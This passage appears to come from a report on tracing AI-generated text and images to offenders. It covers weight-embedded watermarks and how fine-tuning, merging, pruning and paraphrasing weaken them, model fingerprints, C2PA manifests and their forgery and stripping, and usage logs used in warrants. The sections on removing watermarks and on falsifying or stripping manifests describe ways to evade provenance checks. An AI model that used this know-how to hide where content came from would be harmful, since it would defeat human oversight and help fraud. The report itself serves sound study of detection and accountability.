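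PRO replaces the arbitrary rule with a trained one. A small second network uses the preceding words to score every possible next word, and the score determines how strongly the watermark favours that word. The developer trains this network together with the language model, so the rule shifts towards patterns that the model can reproduce, and keeps the small network as the detector. On Meta's Llama-3-8B, PRO detected 99% of marked 200-token texts at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 96% for distillation.

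PRO also damaged the writing less than distillation did. Researchers usually estimate this damage from perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower values suggest more natural writing. The median perplexity was 4.2 for PRO and 4.9 for distillation.

### Adding a secret change to the weights

GaussMark needs no training. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, explain how it works. The developer chooses part of the model, adds a small random number to each weight there, and keeps the list of random numbers as the secret key. To test a text, the developer returns to the original model and calculates the text's gradient, which is the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more probable. For text from the marked model, this direction tends to agree slightly with the key, because the developer moved the weights that way before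 the model wrote it. The score measures the agreement:

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the key, σ is the standard deviation of its random numbers, and g is the gradient. If a text is independent of the key, ψ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whether a person or a model wrote the text. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false positive rate of 1%.

Larger random numbers make the mark easier to detect but harm the writing more. MarkTune reduces this tradeoff by starting with a weak GaussMark and training the model further. It rewards the model for producing text with a high ψ and penalises it for drifting from ordinary human writing. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on 200-token continuations of news-style text, at a false positive rate of 1%.

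| Method | Qwen3-4B, detected | Qwen3-4B, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, detected | Llama-2-7B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 1% | 4.92 | 1% | 6.55 |
| Distillation | 76% | 5.54 | 58% | 7.04 |
| GaussMark | 79% | 5.16 | 71% | 6.78 |
| MarkTune | 96% | 5.04 | 98% | 6.75 |
| SynthID-Text, added by software | 99% | 5.05 | 99% | 6.73 |

A mark in the weights of an unaltered model can therefore be nearly as easy to detect as Google's software watermark, with a similar loss of quality. When Zhao's team left out the penalty, detection on Qwen3-4B rose to 99%, but perplexity also rose, to 5.88.

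OpenStamp, the watermark from Bakshi and colleagues, changes only the model's last layer, which converts its internal calculations into a score for each word. It sorts contexts into groups by meaning and gives each group a green list, so a paraphrased sentence should still get much the same list. The detector calculates the ratio between the text's probabilities under the marked model and the original. Unlike GaussMark's score, this ratio has no fixed distribution for unmarked text, so the developer has to estimate the false positive rate from examples, and the estimate may be wrong for writing unlike those examples.

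OpenStamp works only if the developer keeps the original weights secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. The same reasoning applies to GaussMark. A user who had the original weights would also have no reason to run the marked version.

### Tuned versions and image models

Developers often release several versions of a model, tuned for chat, mathematics and so on. Distilling a watermark into a tuned version can ruin it. When Chen and colleagues tried this with a Llama model tuned for mathematics, its score on school-level problems fell almost to zero. WAPITI marks the base model instead, isolates the change in its weights, and adds that change to each tuned version:

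marked tuned weights = tuned weights + λ × (marked base weights − base weights)

The developer sets the watermark's strength with λ. The method works because watermarking and tuning move the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so the two changes hardly interfere. The mathematics model kept its score, but the watermark did not transfer equally well to every model. Chen's team measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, rather than by the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. With a green-list watermark, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.92 for three tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, but only 0.61 for a chat version of the smaller Pythia-1.4B.

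For images, the best-known method is Stable Signature, which Fernandez and colleagues published in 2023. Generators like Stable Diffusion first produce a compressed version of a picture, and a part of the model called the decoder expands it into pixels. Stable Signature trains the decoder to hide a 48-bit number in every picture, with little effect on quality. A detector reads the number and counts how many bits match the developer's record. About half would match by chance. Fernandez's team cropped pictures from a marked generator to a tenth of their area and still traced more than 90% of them, with a false positive rate below one in a million. That rate is far stricter than in any of the text results above, because an image has much more room for a signal.

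### What ordinary changes leave behind

People alter open-weight models for many reasons unrelated to watermarks. They quantise a model, storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a cheaper computer. They prune it by setting the less important weights to zero. They also merge models by combining their weights, and fine-tune them by training them further.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tests how well watermarks in Llama-2-7B survive these changes. Xue and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the share of watermarked 200-token texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

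| Change to the model | Distillation, Llama-2-7B | GaussMark, Llama-2-7B | Distillation, Llama-3-8B | PRO, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 91–95% | 94–98% |
| Half the weights pruned | 98–100% | 91–97% | 86–91% | 96–97% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 30% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 55% | 66% | 23% | 37% |
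| Fine-tuned on general web text | 22% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |

The fine-tuning rows give the result after the longest run, which was 2,500 training steps for Llama-2-7B and 1,500 for Llama-3-8B. The mathematics data for both models consisted of instructions and answers, but the researchers looked for the watermark in continuations of general web text.

Quantisation and pruning do little harm to a watermark because their designers try to keep the model's output the same, which preserves the watermark too. Many people use quantisation to run large models on home computers, and someone who compresses an official release this way would probably leave the watermark intact.

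Fine-tuning is much more damaging. Ordinary text contains green and red words in their natural proportions, so a model that trains on it gradually loses its preference for green. Xue's team confirmed this by fine-tuning two marked models. The watermark faded in the one trained on ordinary text and survived in the one trained on marked text. The writing did not become less fluent as the mark faded. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the distilled model's median perplexity fell from 6.6 to 5.5 during fine-tuning on web text.

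PRO's results also show that a weak watermark can have a high AUROC. Xue and colleagues describe detectability as high when AUROC is at least 0.80, and PRO scored 0.81 after fine-tuning on mathematics. At a false positive rate of 5%, however, the detector caught 37% of marked texts.

The watermark tends to fade fastest in the kind of text the user trains on. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned watermarked versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on German or mathematics. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the kind of text used for fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other text.

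Bakshi's team found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned marked models to follow instructions, again at a false positive rate of 1%. OpenStamp still detected every marked continuation of a news-style text, but only 70% of marked replies to instructions. GaussMark detected 78% of the continuations and 30% of the replies, and distillation detected 95% and 9%. Most published tests use news-style text, so they may overstate how well a watermark would work against fraud. A fraudster who fine-tuned a model on scam messages would probably weaken the mark most in scam messages.

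Merging may be less of a threat than the table suggests, because mixing a marked model with its unmarked original is close to the worst case. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, but people usually merge models derived from the same release, which would all carry its watermark.

Scharff's team also trained a watermark to survive merging. At each training step, they temporarily mixed the student with the unmarked original, then adjusted the student to make the mixture match the teacher. This raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. When they merged two fine-tuned versions of their marked model, the merged model had a stronger watermark than either version, probably because merging diluted the changes from fine-tuning.

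Longer training on marked text also helps a watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a watermark into a small GPT-2 model using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million, starting from random weights so that the model never saw unmarked text. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector caught 91% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 48% for ordinary distillation. After fine-tuning on web text, the difference was smaller, at 57% compared with 47%. A developer would have to mark the text for an entire training run to get this benefit, and nobody has shown that it carries over to large models.

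Attempts to remove a watermark by rewriting the text, rather than changing the model, have had mixed results. At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenStamp's detector caught 91% of paraphrased texts from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B. MarkTune's detector caught about 84% of texts after light paraphrasing but only about 26% after heavy paraphrasing. It also caught about 85% of texts that Zhao's team had translated into French and back. Detectors usually do worse on translated text, and this one may have done better because the team's small translation model stayed close to the original wording.

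### Determined removal

Ordinary users make all of those changes, except the paraphrasing and translation, without thinking about the watermark. Someone who wants to remove it can choose the changes that damage it most, combine them and continue for as long as necessary. Casper and colleagues warn that even the more robust marks remain vulnerable to combinations of changes, and that researchers have no standard test for them.

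Further training is the most obvious threat to a watermark. Bakshi's team tested four watermarks embedded in model weights, and all of them weakened steadily as the team trained the models on web text, although OpenStamp lasted longest. The run used about 60 million tokens, whereas developers train new models on trillions. Removing a watermark therefore takes far less training than building an unmarked model of the same quality.

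Crude attempts to remove a watermark can ruin the model. Bakshi's team wiped the layer that OpenStamp had altered and tried to retrain it from scratch. After 800 million tokens of training, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 before the wipe, so it was useless for writing.

Chen and colleagues argue that WAPITI has a defence of this kind, because the fine-tuning that removed its mark also made the model worse at mathematics or answering questions. This would protect the mark in a model that people want for those skills, but it is unlikely to deter someone who wants to write fraudulent messages.

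Stable Signature has proved fragile too. Its mark depends on the decoder, a small part of the model that a user can alter separately, and researchers later removed the mark without visibly degrading the pictures.

Someone who tries to remove a watermark may not know whether it worked, since the developer can keep the detector private. But many offenders may not need to try, because they can download a copy of the model that somebody else has altered. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. If the original models had carried watermarks, this fine-tuning could have weakened the watermarks as a side effect.

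### Planted fingerprints

A company that releases a model under a restrictive licence may want to know whether someone else is selling access to it. The company can plant a fingerprint in the weights before release, then query a suspected service to check for it.

To create older fingerprints, the developer trains the model to give particular answers to particular questions. One scheme uses up to 1,024 question-and-answer pairs. In one of them, the model replies "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, found that fine-tuning, pruning or even a short standing instruction from the service's operator often stopped these fingerprints from working.

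Their alternative is a watermark that the model adds only when the conversation concerns a chosen subject or language, in this case French. The owner sends the service 1,000 questions in French, joins the replies together and tests the whole text for the mark, for about 20 cents. The team planted this fingerprint in three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It worked every time, including after quantisation, pruning, paraphrasing and further training on French conversations, and it had little effect on the models' scores in standard tests.

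The fingerprint survives because the owner can collect as much text as the test needs. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and fine-tuning has almost erased the watermark, so that 26% of tokens are green instead of 25%. A single reply of 200 tokens would score about 0.3 standard deviations above chance, and a test with a 1% false positive rate would catch only about 2% of such replies. A thousand replies contain 200,000 tokens and would score about 10 standard deviations above chance. An investigator with one anonymous message can run only the single-reply test. Gloaguen and colleagues describe watermarks for text from open-weight models as "not yet suitable for deployment", because they harm quality and fade under ordinary fine-tuning.

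A planted fingerprint could still help with some crimes. If a fraudulent website uses a chatbot, investigators can question it while it still answers and use the fingerprint to identify the model. They can't do this with a model on a fraudster's own computer unless they seize the computer, and then they could also compare the model's weights with those of published models. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from weights alone, although these do not yet handle merged models.

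### The mark names the model, not the user

Even a perfect watermark embedded in the weights would identify only the model, because every downloader normally gets the same weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and their co-authors point out that watermarks encoding a user's number can't work when the developer releases a single fixed model.

The mark identifies only the model, so a firearms examiner would call it a class characteristic, but knowing the model can still help. If many fraud victims submitted the messages they received, a watermark could show which models fraudsters prefer, and developers could respond in their next release. Police could also use it to work out which hosting companies to approach, in case the sender had used a rented copy of the model instead of a local one.

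### Could each downloader get a different copy?

A developer could try to trace outputs to the person who downloaded the model by giving each copy a different watermark. This would be easy with GaussMark, because each copy needs only a new set of random numbers. "The Stable Signature" proposes something similar, with a different hidden number in each customer's decoder.

For text, a typical message would provide too little evidence to identify the downloader. GaussMark detected 71% of marked 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B at a threshold of 2.33. If the scores of marked texts vary as much as those of unmarked ones, their average score is about 2.9. But to search the keys of a million downloaders, a developer would need a threshold of about 5.6, which only about 1 marked text in 300 would reach. If the average score grows with the square root of a text's length, as it does for green-list counts,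 a text would need about 750 tokens to have an even chance of reaching that threshold. MarkTune gives a stronger signal, but the developer would have to train every copy separately.

Longer texts and images would make the individual mark readable, but the mark would identify only the person who first downloaded the file. Open-weight licences generally allow people to pass models on, and much of the models' value comes from this. If a volunteer published a compressed version and 100,000 people used it, all the text they generated with it would carry the volunteer's mark. Police would have the same problem as with a gun that has changed hands, except that the first owner of a model still has a copy and so remains a plausible suspect.

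Leaks would have the same effect without the downloader's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. An individual mark might have helped Meta find the source of the leak, but it would not have identified the people who used the leaked copy. Someone who planned to misuse a model could also download it under a false name.

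People can deliberately weaken the marks by pooling their copies. If two people average the weights of their GaussMark copies, each person's random numbers remain at half strength, and the average score for each key falls from 2.9 to about 1.4. With ten copies, it falls to about 0.3. A mark shared by all the copies would survive, so the developer could still recognise the model but not tell who had supplied it. Mathematicians have designed codes that can identify at least one member of a group that pools its copies, but the length of the code must grow roughly with the square of the group's size, and a long code does not fit in a short text.

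Individual marks are better suited to a small, controlled release, such as giving a model to fifty outside testers before publication. The developer knows who the testers are, has only fifty keys to check and can forbid them to share the model. If a copy leaks, the developer can examine the file itself instead of relying on a few hundred words of its output. The developer loses these advantages once it publishes the weights.

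### The unmarked models already in circulation

Marking new models would leave older ones in circulation. Most of those are probably unmarked, since none of the developers' reports that Casper's team examined mentions provenance techniques. Developers can't usefully mark them now, because the unmarked originals are already public.

Better models will draw some users away from this stock, but how many depends on what they want to do. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If open-weight models keep improving that quickly, someone who wants an AI agent to break into computer networks has a strong reason to upgrade every year. If nearly all leading developers watermarked their new models, most such users would probably be running a model released with a watermark within a year or two. But a single strong developer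 that refused would give them an unmarked alternative.

Fraudulent messages and abusive images are different, because older models already make them well enough. Stable Diffusion 1 dates from 2022, yet Casper and colleagues, drawing on research published in 2025, list it among the models people commonly use for deepfakes. People still used it after three years of much better image models. One likely reason is its large collection of add-ons, many of which do not work with newer models. For these harms, people could keep using unmarked models for many years after developers began to mark new ones.

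## What can signed provenance metadata show about an output's origin?

Unlike a watermark, provenance metadata is separate from the picture it describes. It can hold far more detail, but anyone can remove it without changing the picture. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers images, video, audio and some documents, such as PDFs. A plain text message has no place to store the record, so the standard can't help with most written fraud.

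### How a file gets its record

Suppose a fraudster asks a hosted image generator for a picture of a flooded house, to illustrate a fake charity appeal. Before the provider's server sends the picture, it attaches a signed record, or manifest:

1. The server lists facts about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and whether AI was involved.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every byte it covers, and adds it to the manifest. If anyone changes one of those bytes, the hash will no longer match.
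3. It signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate from a recognised authority shows who holds the key.
4. It can also get a signed timestamp from an independent service.

A program called a validator later checks the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If somebody edits the picture, software that supports the standard adds its own manifest, and the validator can follow the chain of manifests back to the first. C2PA recommends adding a new manifest only at significant moments, such as when a user exports the finished file.

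### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the manifest and that the parts of the file it covers have not changed since. It doesn't show that the manifest is true. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and its report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

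Making a false manifest takes little skill. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model. They signed each picture with a manifest stating that a photo editor had edited it, and left out the field that would have declared it AI-generated. The standard makes that field optional, so the signatures were valid.

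The team used a self-made certificate, and validators have become stricter about those. According to Kaptur, a website that covers imaging technology, since 2026 only products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme can produce signatures that validate as trusted. But an offender could still run a generated picture through an approved editor that records only the edit.

Even an accurate manifest can mislead viewers. Young and colleagues describe someone who puts a genuine photograph into an AI tool and makes a trivial change. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, but if a website shows only an "AI" label, a real event looks invented. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the edit occurred and what the picture looked like before it.

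The standard also has security flaws. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found several that could matter to an investigation:

- **Stolen or misused keys:** A photographer got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. In 2026 Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
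- **Times and places:** Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can swap it for another. The team also changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature, because the camera had left that part of the file outside the hash.
- **Expiry:** A picture from an Arizona government pilot validated in January 2025 but not a year later, although the file had not changed.

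A false timestamp could send an investigator to the wrong part of a provider's logs, and an expired certificate could cause trouble in a trial held years after the offence. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA as legal evidence yet. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026 but addressed none of the rest in its April version.

### What the fraudster's picture loses

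If the fraudster crops the picture of the flooded house in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor keeps the original manifest and adds its own, so a validator can still show which generator made the picture. Other editors may drop the manifest, or keep it with a hash that no longer matches the picture.

The fraudster then takes a screenshot. The phone saves the pixels on the screen as a new file without the old manifest, so the generator's name, the time and the edit history are gone, although the picture looks the same.

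Finally, the fraudster posts the screenshot on a social network, which compresses it into a new file. The upload would probably have removed the manifest even without the screenshot, since most upload routes do, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). When a victim sees the appeal, a watermark may be the only trace of the generator left in the file. Nemecek and colleagues could still detect their watermark after shrinking, compressing and enlarging their pictures to imitate a screenshot.

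Someone can remove the manifest completely without attacking the cryptography, and C2PA states in its security guidance that the standard does not protect against this.

### How many platforms keep or show the data?

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested one clip from OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The clip's manifest named Sora and included "Issued by OpenAI". All eight platforms stripped the manifest. Only YouTube told users the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

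At about the same time as the single-clip test, the news site Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

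Some of the failures came from the generators. Meta did not appear to attach C2PA manifests to pictures from its meta.ai service. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta used an older, unsigned field instead, which Instagram recognised in some pictures but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Indicator measured labels, which are less useful to an investigator than the manifest itself. A platform can read a manifest, show a label and then delete the manifest. An Adobe executive told Indicator that platforms also sometimes use the data internally without displaying it. A platform might therefore give police information that a victim can't see. From 2027, California will require large platforms to retain such data where technically feasible.

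These results probably overstate how well the system would trace offenders, because the testers used well-known hosted generators and did not try to hide anything.

### Recovering a lost manifest

A company that signs pictures can keep a copy of every manifest in a database. If a picture later loses its manifest, a reference number watermarked into the pixels can lead to the copy. The company can also store a perceptual hash, calculated from a simplified version of the picture. Small changes such as compression usually leave this hash the same or nearly the same, so the company can search for the original without a watermark.

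Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that these checks could produce. Only 20 justified high confidence in a picture's history. In all 20, either the manifest was still attached and its hash matched the file, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched. The watermark can therefore help when somebody has simply deleted a picture's manifest, but not with the fraudster's screenshot, which is a different file with a different hash.

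An investigator could still use the weaker result. If the watermark survived the screenshot, its reference number would lead to the provider and to a manifest that records when the server made the picture. The provider could search its logs for the account. Young's team recommends making such low-confidence results available to forensic investigators but not to the general public.

Perceptual hashes need more caution, because different pictures can produce the same hash. Young and colleagues want a person to review every possible match. As with ballistic images, a larger database would produce more false candidates. Nemecek and colleagues warn that an attacker can also design a picture to match somebody else's record, which would make an innocent source look responsible.

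Comparing watermarks with manifests can also expose some false manifests. Nemecek's team built a check that looks for images with an AI watermark and a manifest that doesn't mention AI. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, but the team had added the watermark itself after switching off the one supplied with Stable Diffusion XL. An offender could switch off the supplied watermark without adding another, and the check would then have no watermark to compare with the false manifest.

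### Why missing metadata says so little

Someone who runs an open-weight model locally decides whether to sign a picture, which key to use and what to put in the manifest. A developer could supply signing software with the model, but the owner of an ordinary PC can replace or modify any program on it. Young and colleagues explain that security hardware can stop a thief from copying the key but does much less to stop another program on the same computer from using it. Phones offer better protection because they can report whether the signing software is running unmodified. The team expects malicious pictures from open-source models to carry no manifest.

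If an offender signed files with a home-made key, the signatures would link those files to each other, and police might find the key on a seized computer. Few offenders have any reason to take that risk when they can leave their files unsigned.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing manifest could be suspicious only if nearly all genuine files had one. In mid-2026, however, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reported manifests on only 15 of 6,845 images it had collected online, or 0.22%. If genuine photographs carry manifests at that rate and fakes never do, a missing manifest multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by only 1/0.9978, or about 1.002. A missing manifest also doesn't show whether a picture came from a local or a hosted model, since pictures from hosted generators usually lose their manifests before reaching the victim.

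### Signing real photographs instead

Some researchers would rather mark authentic recordings than AI outputs. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, argues that cameras and microphones should sign recordings as they make them. Governments would then have to regulate a limited number of hardware manufacturers instead of every AI model in the world. Kherraz gives the example of Blu-ray players, whose makers already need licences and secret keys. Signed originals would also expose fakes made without AI and old photographs passed off as new.

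Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023, and Nikon, Sony, Canon and Google followed. These cameras generally sign a picture after software has processed it. Apple (2026) objects that an attacker could alter the picture before it is signed. Apple introduced its own system, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. The camera sensor signs the raw data before the phone's software can alter it, and the phone adds two timestamps, one from before the shot and one from after. If the photographer wants a verified picture, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable image and sign the result.

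Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the feature the most reliable approach to capture so far. Gregory works at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has campaigned for such features for more than a decade. But a sensor can only confirm what light reached it, so it can't rule out that someone photographed an AI image on a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the feature's fraud checks look for this.

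Assigning signing keys to cameras involves a tradeoff between privacy and security. If every camera has its own key, anyone can collect the pictures signed with it and perhaps work out who took them, which could endanger a journalist. Sharing a key among many cameras makes this harder, but one theft then casts doubt on all their pictures. Kherraz suggests giving each camera a set of keys to choose from at random. Apple puts the same signature on every finished picture, so outsiders can't tell whether two came from the same phone, but Apple can still revoke a single picture or everything from one sensor. This protection depends on Apple's servers, one of the objections from software developers reported in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

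Cost will slow adoption. According to the photography website PhotoWorkout, Canon sells its signing service by subscription and for only two camera models. Apple's system needs a new high-end phone. People will keep using older cameras for years. A signed photograph can also lose its signature in an ordinary edit or upload.

Many genuine pictures would still be unsigned even after most people had switched to tools that sign them. Suppose 1 picture in 1,000 is fake, no fakes have a valid signature, and 90% of genuine pictures reach the viewer with one. Of 100,000 pictures, 100 would be unsigned fakes and 9,990 would be unsigned but genuine, so only about 1% of the unsigned pictures would be fake. Distrusting every unsigned picture would mostly hurt honest people, including those who film human rights abuses on cheap phones.

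Camera signing is most useful to someone who has the original. If a blackmailer alters a signed photograph, its owner can produce the original and show what changed. But the altered picture doesn't contain a signature from the blackmailer, and comparing the two versions doesn't show which model made the change or who ran it. Someone who photographs a fake with a signing camera to make it look real might be traceable, since a key unique to that camera could lead police to its owner.

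## What can usage logs reveal, and where do they stop?

Anyone who handles an AI output can damage its watermark or provenance metadata, because both travel with it. A usage log stays on the provider's servers, so a fraudster who rewords a message ten times does not change the provider's copy of the first version.

A hosted service can record the account, time, prompt and reply, as well as any uploaded files and the network address the request came from. If the customer is running an agent, the service can also record the commands the agent ran and the websites it opened. Providers mostly decide how much of this to keep, although some EU and Chinese rules require certain services to keep logs.

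### Finding the right entry

An investigator usually starts with a suspicious text and needs to find the log entry for it. The quickest method is to compare hashes, the short codes that also protect C2PA manifests. The provider hashes every reply as it sends it, and later hashes the suspicious text and looks for the same code. Two different texts almost never share a hash, so a match on a long reply is close to conclusive. But the hashes won't match if someone has added a single space or copied only part of the reply.

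Approximate matching tolerates small edits. The provider splits the message being traced and each logged reply into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words, and counts how many they share. A 100-word message contains 96 such sequences, and changing one word in the middle breaks 5 of them. Changing every tenth word still leaves 50 intact, far more than two unrelated messages would normally share, but a thorough paraphrase might leave none.

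The provider can find paraphrases by searching its logs by meaning. A small model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the provider looks for the lists closest to that of the text it is tracing. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues tested this method by searching a database of 15 million AI-generated texts. They detected 80–97% of paraphrased texts at a false positive rate of 1%, a much better result than most watermarks give after heavy rewording.

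That test checked whether a text had come from the model. Finding the right account is harder, because many customers ask for similar things. Suppose a service has 10 billion replies on file, and 1 unrelated reply in a million is similar enough to count as a match. The search would return about 10,000 false matches. If the investigator knew which day the fraudster wrote the message, and the file covered a hundred days, about 100 would remain. Even an exact match can be ambiguous if the text is short and ordinary, since thousands of accounts may have received the same one-line notice about a missed parcel.

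### From an account to a name

Police can use an account to identify a person in several ways. A paying customer has a card or bank account, and the bank knows who holds it. The network address belongs to an internet company, which can often identify the subscriber who was using it at a given time. Free accounts opened through a service that hides the user's address reveal much less, and stolen accounts lead police to the wrong person.

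In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out what police need before a company must hand over these records. They can get a customer's name, address and payment details with a subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval. To get the content of communications, they generally need a warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and replies count as content. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. Federal agents seem to agree, since they have obtained warrants for data from OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for user content. xAI's policy is looser and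 also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

### A warrant that began with two prompts

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data became public in October 2025. According to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), the case is *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine. Homeland Security agents wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and replies.

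The agents quoted the prompts and replies in their application and asked OpenAI for the matching account's details, including names, addresses, payment data and other conversations. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers a false match very unlikely because the replies were long and specific. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* notes that the prompts seem to have had nothing to do with the alleged crimes. Like a serial number, they could help identify the account, but only because the suspect had repeated them to a stranger.

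OpenAI sent police a spreadsheet, and police have arrested a suspect. The spreadsheet's contents are not public, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the arrest. The warrant suggests that OpenAI can find an account from a conversation, but it is weaker evidence that police solved the case using the log.

The same ability worries privacy lawyers. If OpenAI can find the one account that received a particular reply, it can probably list every account that entered a particular prompt. Pfefferkorn calls a demand for such a list a "reverse prompt warrant", because police would start with the words and work back to the suspects. These demands could grow quickly, judging by Google's experience. Police began asking Google to identify every phone that had been near a crime scene, and these "geofence" warrants grew to more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Google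 eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

The Supreme Court ruled on one of those warrants in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had used it to look for a man who robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). The Court held that obtaining phone location data from Google is a search under the Fourth Amendment. But it left lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*). Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn had predicted that *Chatrie* would not settle the question for chatbots, and that prediction looks sound because the ruling was narrow.

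### Chat records as evidence against a known suspect

In most of the well-documented cases, police start with a suspect and then read the chats. In the trial of Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom prosecutors accuse of starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, jurors saw requests to ChatGPT for pictures of a burning city. The agent who described the requests had helped retrieve data from Rinderknecht's two phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). Prosecutors relied on phone location data, security cameras and witnesses to place him at the scene, and used the chats mainly to argue motive.

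The jury split 10–2 in favour of the defence, TechSpot (2026) reported, and the judge set a retrial for 19 October, according to Claims Journal (2026).

Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarises a Washington Post review that found 12 court cases in two years in which someone cited chatbot logs. The true number is probably higher, since police don't have to present everything they collect. Police often don't need to get logs from the provider, because many people unlock their phones when an officer asks, and the officer can then read their chat history. In one fraud investigation, an executive tried to keep conversations with Claude out of the case by comparing them to talks with a lawyer, but the judge rejected the argument.

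OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. The number is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Most fraud victims never see a prompt, so the police have no conversation to quote in a warrant application.

### What the companies find for themselves

Providers can also search their logs without waiting for the police. OpenAI uses software to scan conversations and passes worrying ones to human reviewers, who report a user if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. Reports by AI companies to the FBI have led to prosecutions and at least one conviction, according to the review that Slashdot quotes.

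OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of the misuse they detect. In June 2025 OpenAI described a covert propaganda operation, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media comments. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to draft an internal performance review explaining how they ran the operation. OpenAI found that the review was consistent with the posts it could see on public platforms. The trace therefore depended on the prompts, the public posts and the operators' carelessness.

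In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with partners, but did not publicly name a culprit. Three months later it said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, but it published little of the technical evidence.

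These reports show that logs can connect activities that no single victim could have linked. A company that sees one account attacking 17 organisations knows immediately that the attacks are related, whereas police using ballistic images have to infer a link from scratches. But outsiders can't check the attributions against the logs, and the companies can report only the misuse they noticed.

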